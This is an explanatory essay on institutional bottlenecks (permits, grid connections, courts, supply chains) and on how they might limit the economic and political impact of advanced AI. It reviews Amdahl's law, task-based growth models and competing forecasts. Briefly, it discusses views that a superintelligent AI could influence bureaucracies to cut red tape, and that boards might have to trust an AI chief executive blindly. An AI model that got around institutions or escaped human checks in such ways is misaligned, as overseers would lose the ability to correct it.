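# Institutional bottlenecks to rapid technological and political change

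## What an institutional bottleneck is and how it limits speed

An institutional bottleneck is a step that needs an institution's consent, work or time, and so limits the speed of the whole undertaking. Governments, courts and corporations impose such steps, as do public opinion and supply chains, which are institutions only in a loose sense. These steps matter most to a capable actor, meaning a person, group, firm, state or AI system that plans and executes much better than those around it. A capable actor can finish its own share of the work very quickly, so how fast it can change the world depends on whether it needs others and how long they take.

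A company that could design a data centre in a day would still have to wait for a permit, a grid connection and a transformer, which converts the grid's voltage to one the site can use. The trade magazine Electrical Contractor reports that a 100-megawatt connection takes seven years on average in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data centre market, and that most manufacturers take two to four years to supply a large power transformer. The seven-year average may be a little high, since Dominion Energy, the area's utility, said in 2024 that some large data centres would wait as long as seven years, according to Fortune (2025). The same article described about three years as typical of most of the US and reported on data centres in Santa Clara, California, that stood empty for lack of grid power. Customers typically want their electricity within two years, Kathryn Burke of the insurance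 firm Marsh told Fortune (2026).

Suppose the design used to take a year and the connection takes seven. Doing the design in a day turns eight years into seven.

In planning, lead time is the time between ordering or starting something and having it. The critical path is the longest chain of steps that must follow one another, and it sets the shortest possible duration of a project. If the company orders a four-year transformer on the same day that it applies for a seven-year connection, the transformer is off the critical path, and a faster transformer factory would not speed up the project. If the connection took only three years, the transformer would be on the critical path instead. Quartz (2026) describes an American grid where queues, equipment and transmission lines all delay projects at the same time, and the lines alone take a decade to build.

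### Three kinds of delay

Three things have to happen during the wait for a grid connection. The utility has to agree to it, the utility's engineers have to study what the new load would do to the grid, and crews have to put up lines and install equipment, which has to be manufactured first.

A change is waiting for permission when someone whose agreement it requires has not yet agreed. Political scientists call any person or body with this power to block a change a veto player. Giving consent can take only a minute, so persuasion, pressure or a change in the law can in principle shorten the wait enormously.

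A change can also be delayed while other people do their work or adjust their habits, even if nobody objects to it. A hospital's managers may welcome a new system and still take two years to retrain staff and rearrange wards. Such delays make up much of what economists call diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy along with the changes in organisation and law that its use requires. More labour, including AI labour, can shorten these delays, except where particular people have to learn something themselves.

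Physical processes, such as concrete curing and cell cultures growing, also take time that no official can waive. An actor can shorten such a wait only by finding another method, building more capacity or starting earlier.

The five institutions impose these delays in different mixtures:

| Institution | Permission | Other people's work and habits | Physical processes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | Laws, budgets, permits, licences | Officials' time to study a case and write rules | Few |
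| Courts and regulators | Rulings, injunctions, product approvals | Filings, hearings, expert review | Some, such as the length of a drug trial |
| Corporations | Boards, legal and purchasing departments | Retraining, new workflows, reorganisation | Refitting of plants |
| Public opinion | Elections, referendums, local opposition | Users' trust and routines | None |
| Supply chains | Export licences, a supplier's choice of customers | Full order books, scarce skilled workers | Mining, manufacture, testing, transport |

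Public opinion differs from the other bottlenecks because no one has to apply to the public for approval. People can still withhold consent after a decision is made, by voting a government out or blocking a building site. Organised public or political resistance provoked by a change, or by its speed, is usually called backlash.

### Amdahl's law

How much does a project gain when only the thinking gets faster? The standard answer comes from computing, where Gene Amdahl gave it in 1967 for machines with many processors. Let p be the share of the original time that gets faster, and s the factor by which it does. Then

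speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The slow part still takes 1 − p of the old total time, the fast part now takes p/s of it, and the speed-up is the old total divided by the new one.

If a 100-month project consists of 40 months of thinking and 60 months of waiting, p is 0.4. Thinking ten times as fast would shorten the project to 64 months, a speed-up of 1.56. Even infinitely fast thinking would leave the 60 months of waiting, so the maximum speed-up from faster thinking is 1.67. Halving the waiting time alone would shorten the project to 70 months, compared with 80 months from doubling the speed of thinking.

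*Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) applies the formula to AI tools for hardware design. If writing a candidate design takes 20% of the time, a tool that writes it twenty times as fast speeds up the whole job by a factor of 1.235, and no tool, however fast, could raise that factor above 1.25. The 20% is an illustrative assumption, not a measurement. Growth economists have a similar result for entire economies, in which a weak link is a task that limits total output however good the other tasks become. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) is a recent treatment of it.

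Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, makes the same point without algebra in *Machines of Loving Grace*. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and hiring more pilots does little good once it has run out of planes. He proposes asking how much greater intelligence would help with any given task, and how soon. The economist Tyler Cowen quoted the passage in *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (Marginal Revolution, 2024) and replied that he sees human imperfections and existing legal and institutional constraints as more binding than Amodei does. In terms of the formula, Cowen thinks p is smaller, as do the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology. They find that AI tends to speed up parts of a workflow that were not the bottleneck, because earlier technologies had already captured most of the gains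 there, and that regulation and other outside constraints keep it from speeding up the bottlenecks.

The formula assumes that the same steps happen one after another and that the slow ones stay as slow as before. *Between Spark and Silicon* concedes that "real workflows are not serial", and that p changes once AI tools also help with testing and debugging. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) takes from optimistic scenarios in the literature a maximum speed-up of about 100 times for cognitive tasks and about 25 times for physical ones, and asks experts what might keep real projects well short of both. If all 60 months of waiting in the example were laboratory work and both maximums held, the project would take 2.8 months, a speed-up of nearly 36 instead of 1.67. These maximums are optimistic, and for at least one task the figure of 100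 also depends on journals and reviewers adapting. Still, almost all of the difference between 1.67 and 36 comes from the assumption about how much the waiting can be shortened.

The size of the job need not stay fixed either. John Gustafson pointed out in 1988 that people with more processors tend to take on more work in the same time, and *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies this to AI agents. A company that cannot open one data centre any sooner can raise its output by planning forty at once. But all forty applications go into the same queues, and filing applications faster than officials can read them makes everyone wait longer, including the applicant. About 410 gigawatts of large projects were waiting to connect to the main Texas grid in April 2026, according to Electrical Contractor. The law firm Foley & Lardner reports that state regulators have less time for pipeline approvals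 and rate cases because AI infrastructure has filled their dockets.

### A chain of approvals

Permission can also be refused. If a project needs n independent approvals, each with probability q, the chance of getting all of them is qⁿ. With twenty approvals at 95% each, that chance is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the project will probably fail even though each approval looks like a formality.

A capable actor can improve these odds by arguing its case better. If that raises the chance of each approval from 95% to 99%, the chance of getting all twenty is 82%. It can also find a version of the project that needs fewer approvals. With five approvals at 95% each, the chance is 77%. Cutting the number of approvals to a quarter therefore helps nearly as much as cutting the risk of refusal at each one by four fifths.

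Independence is a strong assumption. If twenty officials all follow one party leader, there is only one decision, and the chance of success is 95%. Most real cases fall between full independence and full dependence, because officials read the same newspapers and fear the same voters. A crisis that changes one official's mind tends to change many other officials' minds at the same time. This is one reason politics often shows punctuated change, meaning long stretches of little change broken by short bursts of large change. The formula also treats every refusal as final, but many applicants can try again.

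### Slowing an actor and stopping it

Amdahl's law applies when institutions delay an actor, and the approvals formula applies when they may stop it altogether. People often confuse the two when they say that institutions will "hold back" a technology or a would-be dictator. The evidence for slowing is usually much better than the evidence for stopping.

Figures on delay can hide how many projects a bottleneck stops altogether. Researchers at Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, found that projects supplying power to the grid that came online in 2025 had taken a median of five years from requesting a connection to operating commercially, as Fortune reported in 2026. (Data centres, which draw power from the grid, wait separately.) Foley & Lardner, citing the laboratory's 2026 data, points out that the median covers only projects that reach operation, and that most never do. The five-year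 figure alone therefore leaves out the queue's larger effect, which is to end most projects.

An institution that refuses permission can stop an actor outright, whereas physical processes can only slow it, unless what it wants is impossible. Delay can also end a project if the money runs out, a rival gets there first, or opponents use the time to organise. Conversely, a court with full power to forbid a project may fail to prevent it because it rules only after the building is finished. The judges then face a fait accompli, a change that somebody made before others could object and that is hard to undo.

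### Whether the steps can change

In both formulas, the list of steps is fixed, but the dispute over institutional bottlenecks is largely about whether a capable actor can change the list. In the earlier example of a 100-month project, the 60 months of waiting might consist of twenty three-month approvals, one after another. If the rules allow the applicant to file for all twenty on the same day, the waiting falls to three months and the project to 43, even if thinking gets no faster. If thinking also became infinitely fast, the project would take three months. Many rules exist to prevent this, by making one approval a condition of the next.

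Some data centre developers are already bypassing the queue for a grid connection. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Oracle is powering new campuses with on-site natural gas generators so that it can open them without a connection. Quartz, drawing on the International Energy Agency, describes a large number of similar projects, most of them in the US. But generators also have long lead times, and Oracle has borrowed heavily for its campuses. Google and Meta have stayed with the grid, which one team of analysts cites as one reason spending growth among the largest developers is slowing.

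Nobody knows how far this goes when the actor has an AI-enabled strategy, meaning that it uses advanced AI to plan, persuade, negotiate, litigate, build or administer in pursuit of a large goal. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers directed and checked, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) treat the speed of diffusion as one of three main points of disagreement about advanced AI. Some people expect very capable systems to solve their own deployment problems, while others expect approvals, liability, reorganisation and infrastructure to delay adoption however capable the systems become. Sarma and colleagues doubt that present adoption figures can settle the matter, and suspect that we may have to see how far more capable systems deal with real barriers. That may be too pessimistic about single institutions,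 since history has many actors who were much more capable than their neighbours, and records often show which obstacles they got round.

There are four competing views. Narayanan and Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), argue that institutions set the pace, so AI will take decades to transform society even if the technology improves very fast. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, argue that better strategy has diminishing returns, because long-range plans fail in a chaotic world full of other agents, however clever the planner is. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that a capable enough actor gets around institutions, because the most aggressive adopters determine the speed and a superintelligent system could influence bureaucracies to cut red tape. The fourth view is that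 slow institutions hold back benefits and responses more than harms. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a forum post, raises a similar worry when it warns against slowing defensive capabilities while adversaries speed up their offensive ones.

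## The view that institutions set the pace

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument concerns everything that has to happen after a capability exists, and they expect slow effects even from very capable AI. A disappointing model is therefore not evidence for their view. When users disappointed by GPT-5 turned to their essay in 2025, the two replied in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that those readers had possibly misunderstood it. They added that a breakthrough announced tomorrow should not count against their view either.

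### Four stages, each with a speed limit

Narayanan and Kapoor adapt an older theory of how innovations spread. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, illustrates its parts with legal research. Building the next language model is invention, turning it into a better research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to use that tool en masse is diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor divide diffusion once more, into early adoption, when individuals learn to use a product, and adaptation, when organisations, laws and norms change around it. Slides that Narayanan made from the Knight First Amendment Institute essay give each stage a measure and a speed limit:

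| Stage | Example | Measure | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods and capabilities | Language models | Benchmarks | Researchers herding around the same ideas |
| Products | AI code editor | Studies of how much users gain | The "last mile"; reliability |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves; safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Organisational change; laws and norms |

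A method is further from being a product than test results suggest. A model can pass the bar exam, but lawyers' daily work is different from the exam, and they cannot rely on a tool that makes things up. It took decades to turn self-driving cars that usually worked into ones people could depend on. Narayanan also thinks that AI has learned most of what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing. Systems then need users to improve, so slow adoption also slows innovation.

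Early adoption happens at the speed people learn, which is why the share of adults who have tried generative AI is much larger than the share of working hours spent using it. In risky fields, safety rules add to the delay. Malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation discourage doctors from leaving decisions to a chatbot.

Adaptation is the least predictable stage, because it often requires many parties to act together, as the electrification of factories did. American air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the harm from not modernising has become clear. Competition can also offset the gains. Narayanan and Kapoor think that in legal services and scientific research, AI often helps rivals do more against each other without producing much of value to society.

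A company can now release a new capability to hundreds of millions of people overnight. Narayanan and Kapoor call this deployment and distinguish it from diffusion, which depends on how many people use the capability, for how long and for what. They concede that instant deployment has removed an old delay. In the 1990s, households waited for computers and internet access to become cheap, and many people learned to use them at work in the meantime. They judge that removing this delay has sped up diffusion only slightly, but when they wrote this they had not finished the detailed analysis needed to support that judgement.

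### Limits outside the system

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a much better AI system would not simply overcome these limits, because many of them lie outside the system and AI cannot remove them by improving its own technical design. They think even recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, would not lead to superintelligence, because building and deploying powerful systems also runs into external bottlenecks.

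The argument is strongest for adaptation, because changing a model's design cannot amend a statute or get two government departments to agree. It is weak for products, because reliability is a property of the system that developers can improve. Early adoption falls in between. A safer system gives regulators and insurers less to worry about, and one that is easier to use takes less time to learn. Better design could therefore speed up much of the process, and the time saved depends on how much of the total delay comes from organisations and laws.

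Narayanan and Kapoor also write that many of these limits *should* stay outside AI systems, and they call their thesis as much a prescription as a prediction. If a society followed the prescription badly, for instance by letting firms hand AI systems decisions that the law used to reserve for people, the prediction would fail too.

Radiology is their best-known example. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years. There are now more radiologists than there were then, and they earn more. Narayanan cites projections that the field will grow for decades. He does not attribute this to any known skill at which radiologists beat AI, and he suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. The economist Charles Jones does treat the job as a bundle of tasks, and he explains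 the case by weak links: radiologists do more than read scans, and their other work becomes more valuable when scan reading gets cheap. If Jones is right, demand for radiologists will fall once machines can do all of those tasks, though it might not if Narayanan is right.

Tyler Cowen's reply to Amodei raised a further limit of this kind, human imperfection. A hospital could buy excellent AI advice and obtain every approval, and its managers could still misread or ignore the advice. Even a complete reform of the rules would not remove this kind of bottleneck.

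### Markets and bureaucracies already process information

In another essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue that markets, bureaucracies and democracies are themselves ways of processing information, and that AI joins them as another. They are replying to people who expect advanced AI to do away with slow institutions altogether.

No official, firm or voter can take in the full detail of a society of millions. Institutions therefore rely on what Farrell and Shalizi call coarse-grainings, summaries that keep some features of a situation and drop the rest. Buyers can respond to a price without knowing how a factory works. Bureaucracies turn people's circumstances into categories and statistics, and opinion surveys and censuses describe the public to its rulers and to itself. A language model is also a summary of this kind, made from an enormous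 body of text. It gives people a new way to manage complexity, but older summaries, such as prices and official statistics, already organise society.

A benefits office that uses a language model to sort claims still needs legal categories, records and somebody who answers for a wrong decision. Farrell and Shalizi also point out that training for good average performance means accepting worse performance in rare situations, and that a model may not indicate when it is handling one. Offices deal with unusual cases every day, so they have a practical reason to keep staff who can handle them.

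Farrell and Shalizi compare AI to the Industrial Revolution, which they say has gone on for two centuries and brought enormous shocks. They do not claim that change from AI will be slow, and they consider its consequences impossible to predict. They also call it a category error to treat large models as self-motivated agents in the making. If AI systems did come to run firms or offices with little human help, the claim that AI only joins existing institutions would need a new defence.

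### What one free task is worth

Growth economists have expressed the argument mathematically. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) starts from the fact that US income per person has grown by roughly 2% a year for 150 years. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026), a blog post by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, relays Jones's list of innovations from that period: electric light, engines, antibiotics, transistors and the internet. None of them seems to have changed the long-run growth rate, perhaps because each was needed just to keep growth from slowing.

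Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, explain this with a model in which an economy produces output by combining many tasks. Firms can use either people or machines for a task, and they switch to machines once these are cheaper. The tasks are complements, so plenty of one does not easily make up for a shortage of another. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily firms can substitute one task for another. When the price of one task rises by 1% relative to another, firms reduce their relative use of it by about σ%. At σ = 0, they use tasks in fixed proportions. Jones and Tonetti assume that σ is below 1.

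Let F be the output of the task that AI will make free, R the output of all the other tasks, and a and b their weights. Total output Y then follows

Y^(−r) = a·F^(−r) + b·R^(−r), where r = (1 − σ)/σ

Because σ is below 1, r is positive, so a larger F makes its own term smaller. In a competitive market each task earns its marginal product, and the share of output that goes to the first task, s, equals its term divided by the whole: s = a·F^(−r) / Y^(−r). If AI makes F infinite, that term disappears. The other term is still there, and it equals (1 − s)·Y^(−r). The new output therefore satisfies

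Y_new^(−r) = (1 − s)·Y^(−r)

and raising both sides to the power −1/r gives

Y_new / Y = (1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ))

At σ = 0.5 the exponent is −1 and the gain is 1/(1 − s), which is Amdahl's maximum speed-up with s in place of p. Software makes up about 2% of US output, so unlimited free software would raise output by about 2%. If a task that makes up 30% of output became free and unlimited, output would rise by 43%. If the task made up 90%, output would rise tenfold.

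The result depends heavily on σ, as the new level of output shows when the old level is 1:

| Share of output made free | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| 30% | 1.09 | 1.17 | 1.43 | 2.1 |
| 50% | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 4.1 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 2.7 | 10 | 107 |

Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3 in their March 2026 version. A later version apparently uses 0.2, which also fits the 19% gain that Conversable Economist reports for replacing half of all inputs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that other calibrated models of AI-driven growth use values between 0.5 and 0.67. The choice hardly matters when AI replaces a small share of inputs, but when the share is large, it determines whether AI brings a decade of good growth or a different kind of economy.

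Jones and Tonetti give two arguments for a low value of σ. First, most estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour as a whole lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and in their model σ must be lower than this elasticity, because firms can also respond to prices by switching tasks from people to machines. Second, when σ is below 1, a task that becomes very cheap takes a smaller share of spending, and this has happened with computing. A chip today holds about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%.

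The formula keeps R fixed, so it ignores the workers whom machines would free for other tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that infinitely productive machines for all cognitive work, about a third of output, would raise GDP by 18% at σ = 0.3 (the arithmetic gives nearly 19%). But if the displaced workers and their equipment moved to the remaining tasks and were just as productive there, R would grow by half and GDP by about 78%. This is an upper bound, because few accountants, for example, would be equally productive as electricians. The full simulations do let labour move.

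### Are institutions weak links in this sense?

The weak links in the model are tasks that people still have to do, and people improve slowly. In Jones's example, a computer inverts matrices very quickly, but a human has to decide which matrix to invert. The model does not include permits, court rulings or elections. Conversable Economist names organisational and political change as another possible limiting factor.

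This is reasonable, but the share s then becomes a poor guide to a task's importance. A permit office costs a tiny fraction of a country's output, so the formula implies that making permits free and instant would add next to nothing. But if the office stops working, the projects that need its permits stop too. In a weak-link economy, total output falls towards zero as the output of any one essential task does, however small that task's budget. The model therefore probably understates how much output an institutional bottleneck can hold back. It also does not estimate how long institutions take, since its dates are based on how fast machines have replaced human labour in the past.

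### How fast growth accelerates

To find that speed, Jones and Tonetti had a ChatGPT research tool list the essential tasks in several sectors and estimate how automated each one was in each decade. On these estimates, machines did 33% of tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Each year, about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks were automated. Productivity grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster in the tasks machines did than in those people did. If no more tasks had been automated after 1950, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity (growth that more labour and capital do not account for) would not have happened.

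To project future growth, the model also includes research. Machines help produce ideas, ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks. The model is run with two sets of numbers. The first assumes that AI continues the historical pattern of private business, and the second assumes that the whole economy behaves as the computer sector has.

| | AI continues past patterns | Whole economy like computers |
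|---|---|---|
| Yearly lead of machines over people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Remaining human tasks automated per year | 1.7% | 4% |
| Growth, March version | 2.5% by 2075 | Nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Growth at the same point, May slides | 2.6% | 13% |

Each set has three variants: 3% of tasks stay human forever, human tasks dwindle without disappearing, or machines eventually do everything. If AI continues past patterns, the three variants look the same for 75 years, and in 2060 people are only 13% richer than they would be at constant growth (15% on the May slides). If the whole economy behaves like computers, income becomes infinite by about 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. No real economy can have infinite income, so the model breaks down at that point. Jones and Tonetti regard the two sets as extremes and expect the real outcome to be a mix of the two.

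The figures have changed a good deal. Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) quoted an earlier abstract that put the machines' lead at 5 points a year or more, instead of 3. Balsinde's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026) summarised a February talk in which Jones and Tonetti expected explosive growth, if it comes, only after a delay of 75 years. Jones's February slides show only simulations with a slow start. His May slides for a Stanford reunion gave 13% growth as one of two possibilities, under the heading "Moore's Law Everywhere".

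The measurements are also fragile. If the true rate of automation were half of ChatGPT's estimate, the machines' lead in private business would shrink from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. A small error in the other direction matters as well. Whether growth eventually explodes in the variant where human tasks dwindle depends on a number Φ, which measures how strongly growth feeds on itself:

Φ ≈ (0.5% + x/(1 − σ)) / 3%

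Here x is the yearly rate of automation, 0.5% is the rate at which people improve at their tasks, and 3% is the initial growth of total output. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1 and settles at a steady rate if it is below 1. With σ = 0.3, Φ equals 1 when x is 1.75%, and the estimated x for private business is 1.7%. Even below this threshold, the long-run growth rate is 19% a year, although the economy takes a very long time to get near it. The model's long-run prediction is therefore uncertain, and the model supports slow growth over the next few decades only if automation continues at roughly its old pace.

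### Critics of the assumed pace

The blogger behind Bayesian Investor heard Jones speak and accepts the structure of the model. He expects growth of at least 30% by 2040 because he thinks robots will do general physical work as well as a typical person by about 2030. In his view, σ stops mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link, and the remaining limits will be things like energy. The data that Jones and Tonetti use end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from AI systems that can transfer learning between tasks.

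The disagreement is therefore about robots. The blogger's evidence is that the tasks AI can complete at a computer are rapidly getting longer, and he has to assume that physical work will follow the same curve. Jones's counterexample is the self-driving car, which has taken more than twenty years since DARPA, the US defence research agency, held a race for driverless vehicles in 2005. The blogger could answer that software was the obstacle for most of that time and no longer is. Even so, somebody must first build and supply the factories that make the robots.

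In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) objects to Jones and Tonetti's model. In the model, new ideas improve machines at every task in the same proportion, but he thinks strong incentives would direct innovation at the bottleneck tasks. The model also has no separate category for ideas about AI, so it cannot represent AI that improves itself, and it has no digital workers whose number could grow quickly with investment. Finally, AI may change the parameters that Jones and Tonetti estimate from several decades of data, for example by making it easier for scientists to combine earlier results.

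Some of Coey's criticism can be answered. Firms in 1950 also tried to remove their most expensive bottlenecks, so past rates of automation already reflect those efforts. Jones and Tonetti even assume that machines take over the tasks with high labour costs first. Their simulation based on the computer sector, published eighteen days after Coey's post, covers part of what he wanted by modelling an economy in which machines improve much faster than before. It still lacks a separate loop for AI research. Coey concedes that "it takes a model to beat a model" and that suggesting extensions is far easier than building them.

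*Bridging Distant Ideas*, a 2026 paper on AI and research, contrasts Jones and Tonetti's work with a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines eventually take over every task even though the tasks are complements, because machines keep improving at the next task in line about as quickly as at those they already do. That result holds in the limit, with no date given for reaching it. Weak links alone do not guarantee slow growth, because the pace at which machines take over tasks matters just as much.

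### Can the thesis be wrong?

Narayanan and Kapoor say that anyone who shares their causal understanding of AI and society subscribes to the normal-technology thesis, and they admit that this makes the thesis "almost tautological" for many readers. They also decline to describe the world of 2035 or 2045, which people behind the rival scenario AI 2027 consider a defect. *AI is Not Normal Technology* points out that Narayanan and Kapoor exclude superintelligent AI from their account of how people and machines will divide work, because they find the usual concept incoherent. Critics who expect superintelligence will feel that this leaves out the one case that matters.

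They reply in AI as Normal Technology that detailed scenarios make sense only to people who already share the other worldview, and that their own leaves room for political choices nobody can forecast. They do expect the world of 2027 to look much like that of 2025, and they doubt that AI will meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting or persuasion. They acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, which they thought in 2025 was nowhere near happening.

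The reply works for only part of the thesis. It is close to a tautology that several steps lie between a capability and its effects on society, and the AI 2027 camp could accept that. But the claim that those steps take decades is empirical, and it does not follow from the existence of the steps, since four stages could take three years or thirty.

### Observations that would count against it

Shenk (2026), in *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, found that forecasts of what AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1% to 30%. He traces the gap to three assumptions that people can already begin to test. New benchmark records and user numbers will not settle the disagreement, because the view that institutions set the pace is consistent with both.

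Growth figures could fairly soon help test the view that institutions set the pace. In the March simulations, US growth by 2030 is still a little over 2% if AI continues past patterns, and above 6% if the whole economy behaves like the computer sector. Several years of growth above 6%, other than during recovery from a recession, would be very hard to reconcile with the view. Low growth in 2030 would support it, but less decisively, because growth could still accelerate later.

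Jones and Tonetti list tasks that seem likely to need people for at least several decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. The Bayesian Investor blogger predicts that by about 2030 AI will be more productive than people at any of these tasks that economic growth requires. Rewiring is the clearest test of these predictions, since clients care much more about the result than about who does the work.

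The share of income that goes to computers should keep falling if computing gets cheaper while tasks are hard to substitute for one another (a low σ) and automation continues at its old pace. A sustained rise would suggest that machines are taking over new tasks quickly, or that tasks are easier to substitute than Jones and Tonetti assume. Their series comes from 2024 statistics, so it is too early to show much of the effect of recent AI.

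None of these tests isolates the effect of institutions. That would require measuring the time between the arrival of a reliable product and a change in the rules or organisations around it. Narayanan and Kapoor plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that evaluates AI agents, into an early warning system for when agents become capable enough to transform a field. They expect such moments to test their claims about non-technological barriers much more severely. If hospitals, courts and air traffic control then reorganised within two or three years, the estimate of "decades" would be wrong, even though every stage in the chain had still occurred.

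## The view that better strategy meets diminishing returns

An actor that could see years ahead could get around many institutional bottlenecks. It could order electrical transformers before anyone else wanted them and befriend officials long before it needed their approval. Barak and Edelman doubt that even a very intelligent actor could see that far. They expect AI to surpass people at engineering, hacking, marketing and parts of science. They also accept, for the sake of argument, that somebody will build a system able to pursue plans lasting years, but they deny that it would have much of an advantage in making such plans.

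### The AI adviser and the AI chief executive

Barak and Edelman call a goal short-term if people can judge the result on its own merits, as they can with a bridge design, a piece of software or a choice of shares to hold for a week. A strategy for raising a company's value over ten years is long-term, because nobody can assess it with confidence until the company has carried it out. A reader commented on the essay that scientists also pursue programmes lasting decades, while many executives think only about the next quarter. This is a fair criticism of the essay's examples, but it doesn't invalidate the distinction.

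Barak and Edelman imagine an AI adviser that simulates the effects of a decision and recommends, say, selling a product at a loss to gain market share. The managers can follow the reasoning and later check the market share. An AI chief executive would instead choose a strategy whose value depended on a vast tree of moves and countermoves, like a queen sacrifice in chess. It could not explain the strategy briefly, and the benefits would come only if the company kept following it, so the board would have to trust the AI blindly. Barak and Edelman think boards would refuse, and they see little evidence that such strategies work outside games.

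They also object to comparing a future AI with people as they are today. They instead compare two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI. Both have excellent engineers, so the second firm can dominate only if long-range planning is itself a large advantage. People should be able to keep up in other work, partly because checking a solution is usually easier than finding it. Developers may also be able to reuse the useful parts of a system built for long-term work in short-term work.

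Chess is an awkward precedent for this comparison, as one of Barak and Edelman's footnotes shows. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a person and a chess engine consistently beat engines playing alone. There seems to have been no major tournament for such teams since the much stronger AlphaZero appeared, presumably because the human would contribute nothing. Barak and Edelman answer that the world is far less predictable than a chessboard.

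### How far ahead a forecast can reach

Suppose an actor's error about some quantity starts at e and doubles every week, and its forecast becomes useless when the error reaches L. After t weeks the error is e·2ᵗ, so the forecast is useful for

t = log₂(L/e) weeks

If L is 100 times e, the forecast lasts 6.6 weeks. An actor that knows the starting point a thousand times more precisely can forecast log₂(1,000), or about ten, weeks further, for a total of 16.6 weeks. A millionfold improvement adds about twenty weeks. Each further thousandfold improvement takes more resources than the last but still adds only about ten weeks.

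Weather forecasts become random about 15 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). Barak and Edelman expect a similar limit in politics and business, where many agents react to each other, although they do not claim that societies are chaotic in the strict mathematical sense. Beyond some horizon, they argue, the best model predicts no better than a simple rule of thumb, which takes only modest intelligence to use.

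The ten-week figure depends on how fast errors grow. If errors doubled once a year, the same thousandfold improvement would extend forecasts by ten years, longer than most corporate plans. Some evidence suggests that errors in political forecasts grow slowly. Hindustan Times describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues of superforecasters, the most accurate people in large forecasting tournaments. They could tell 300 days ahead which events would happen, as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. If errors doubled every week, those 240 extra days would require a starting point about 20 billion times more accurate, which superforecasters plainly don't have. Skill therefore extends foresight about political events much further than the weekly example suggests, at least within a year.

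### What the Swedish scores can show

As evidence that leadership depends less on raw cognitive ability, Barak and Edelman cite the scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests, collected by the economist Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues:

| Occupation | Standard deviations above average | Yearly earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
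| Heads of firms with 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Heads of firms with 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Heads of firms with 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |

They argue that if fast information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% in that ability. The average head of a large firm is only in about the top fifth. These firms pay their heads three times what doctors earn, so they could presumably hire cleverer people if it helped.

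The table does show that firms and voters also select leaders for other things. But it compares the people who enter different jobs, so it cannot show how much a given leader would gain from being cleverer. Heads of larger firms score higher, the opposite of what one would expect if ability mattered less as decisions got bigger. The argument from pay is also weaker than it looks, because a board that cannot recognise strategic ability cannot reliably hire for it, and Barak and Edelman note that people disagree about how good even well-known chief executives were. Every man in the sample falls within the human range, so we can infer little from the scores about a system far outside it.

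### Winning without seeing far

An actor that adapts quickly may not need long forecasts. In the weekly example, if it measures the situation again every week, its error never grows beyond 2e, however long the project lasts. This works as long as the actor can change course easily. It does not help with a transformer that takes four years to arrive, because the actor has to commit long before it knows what it will need.

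A human chief executive with AI advisers can also correct course every week. But if conditions change every minute, as they do in financial trading, waiting for a person to approve each correction wastes most of the advantage. Barak and Edelman's argument is therefore weakest in fast contests, where the human-led firm has to choose between being slow and letting its AI decide.

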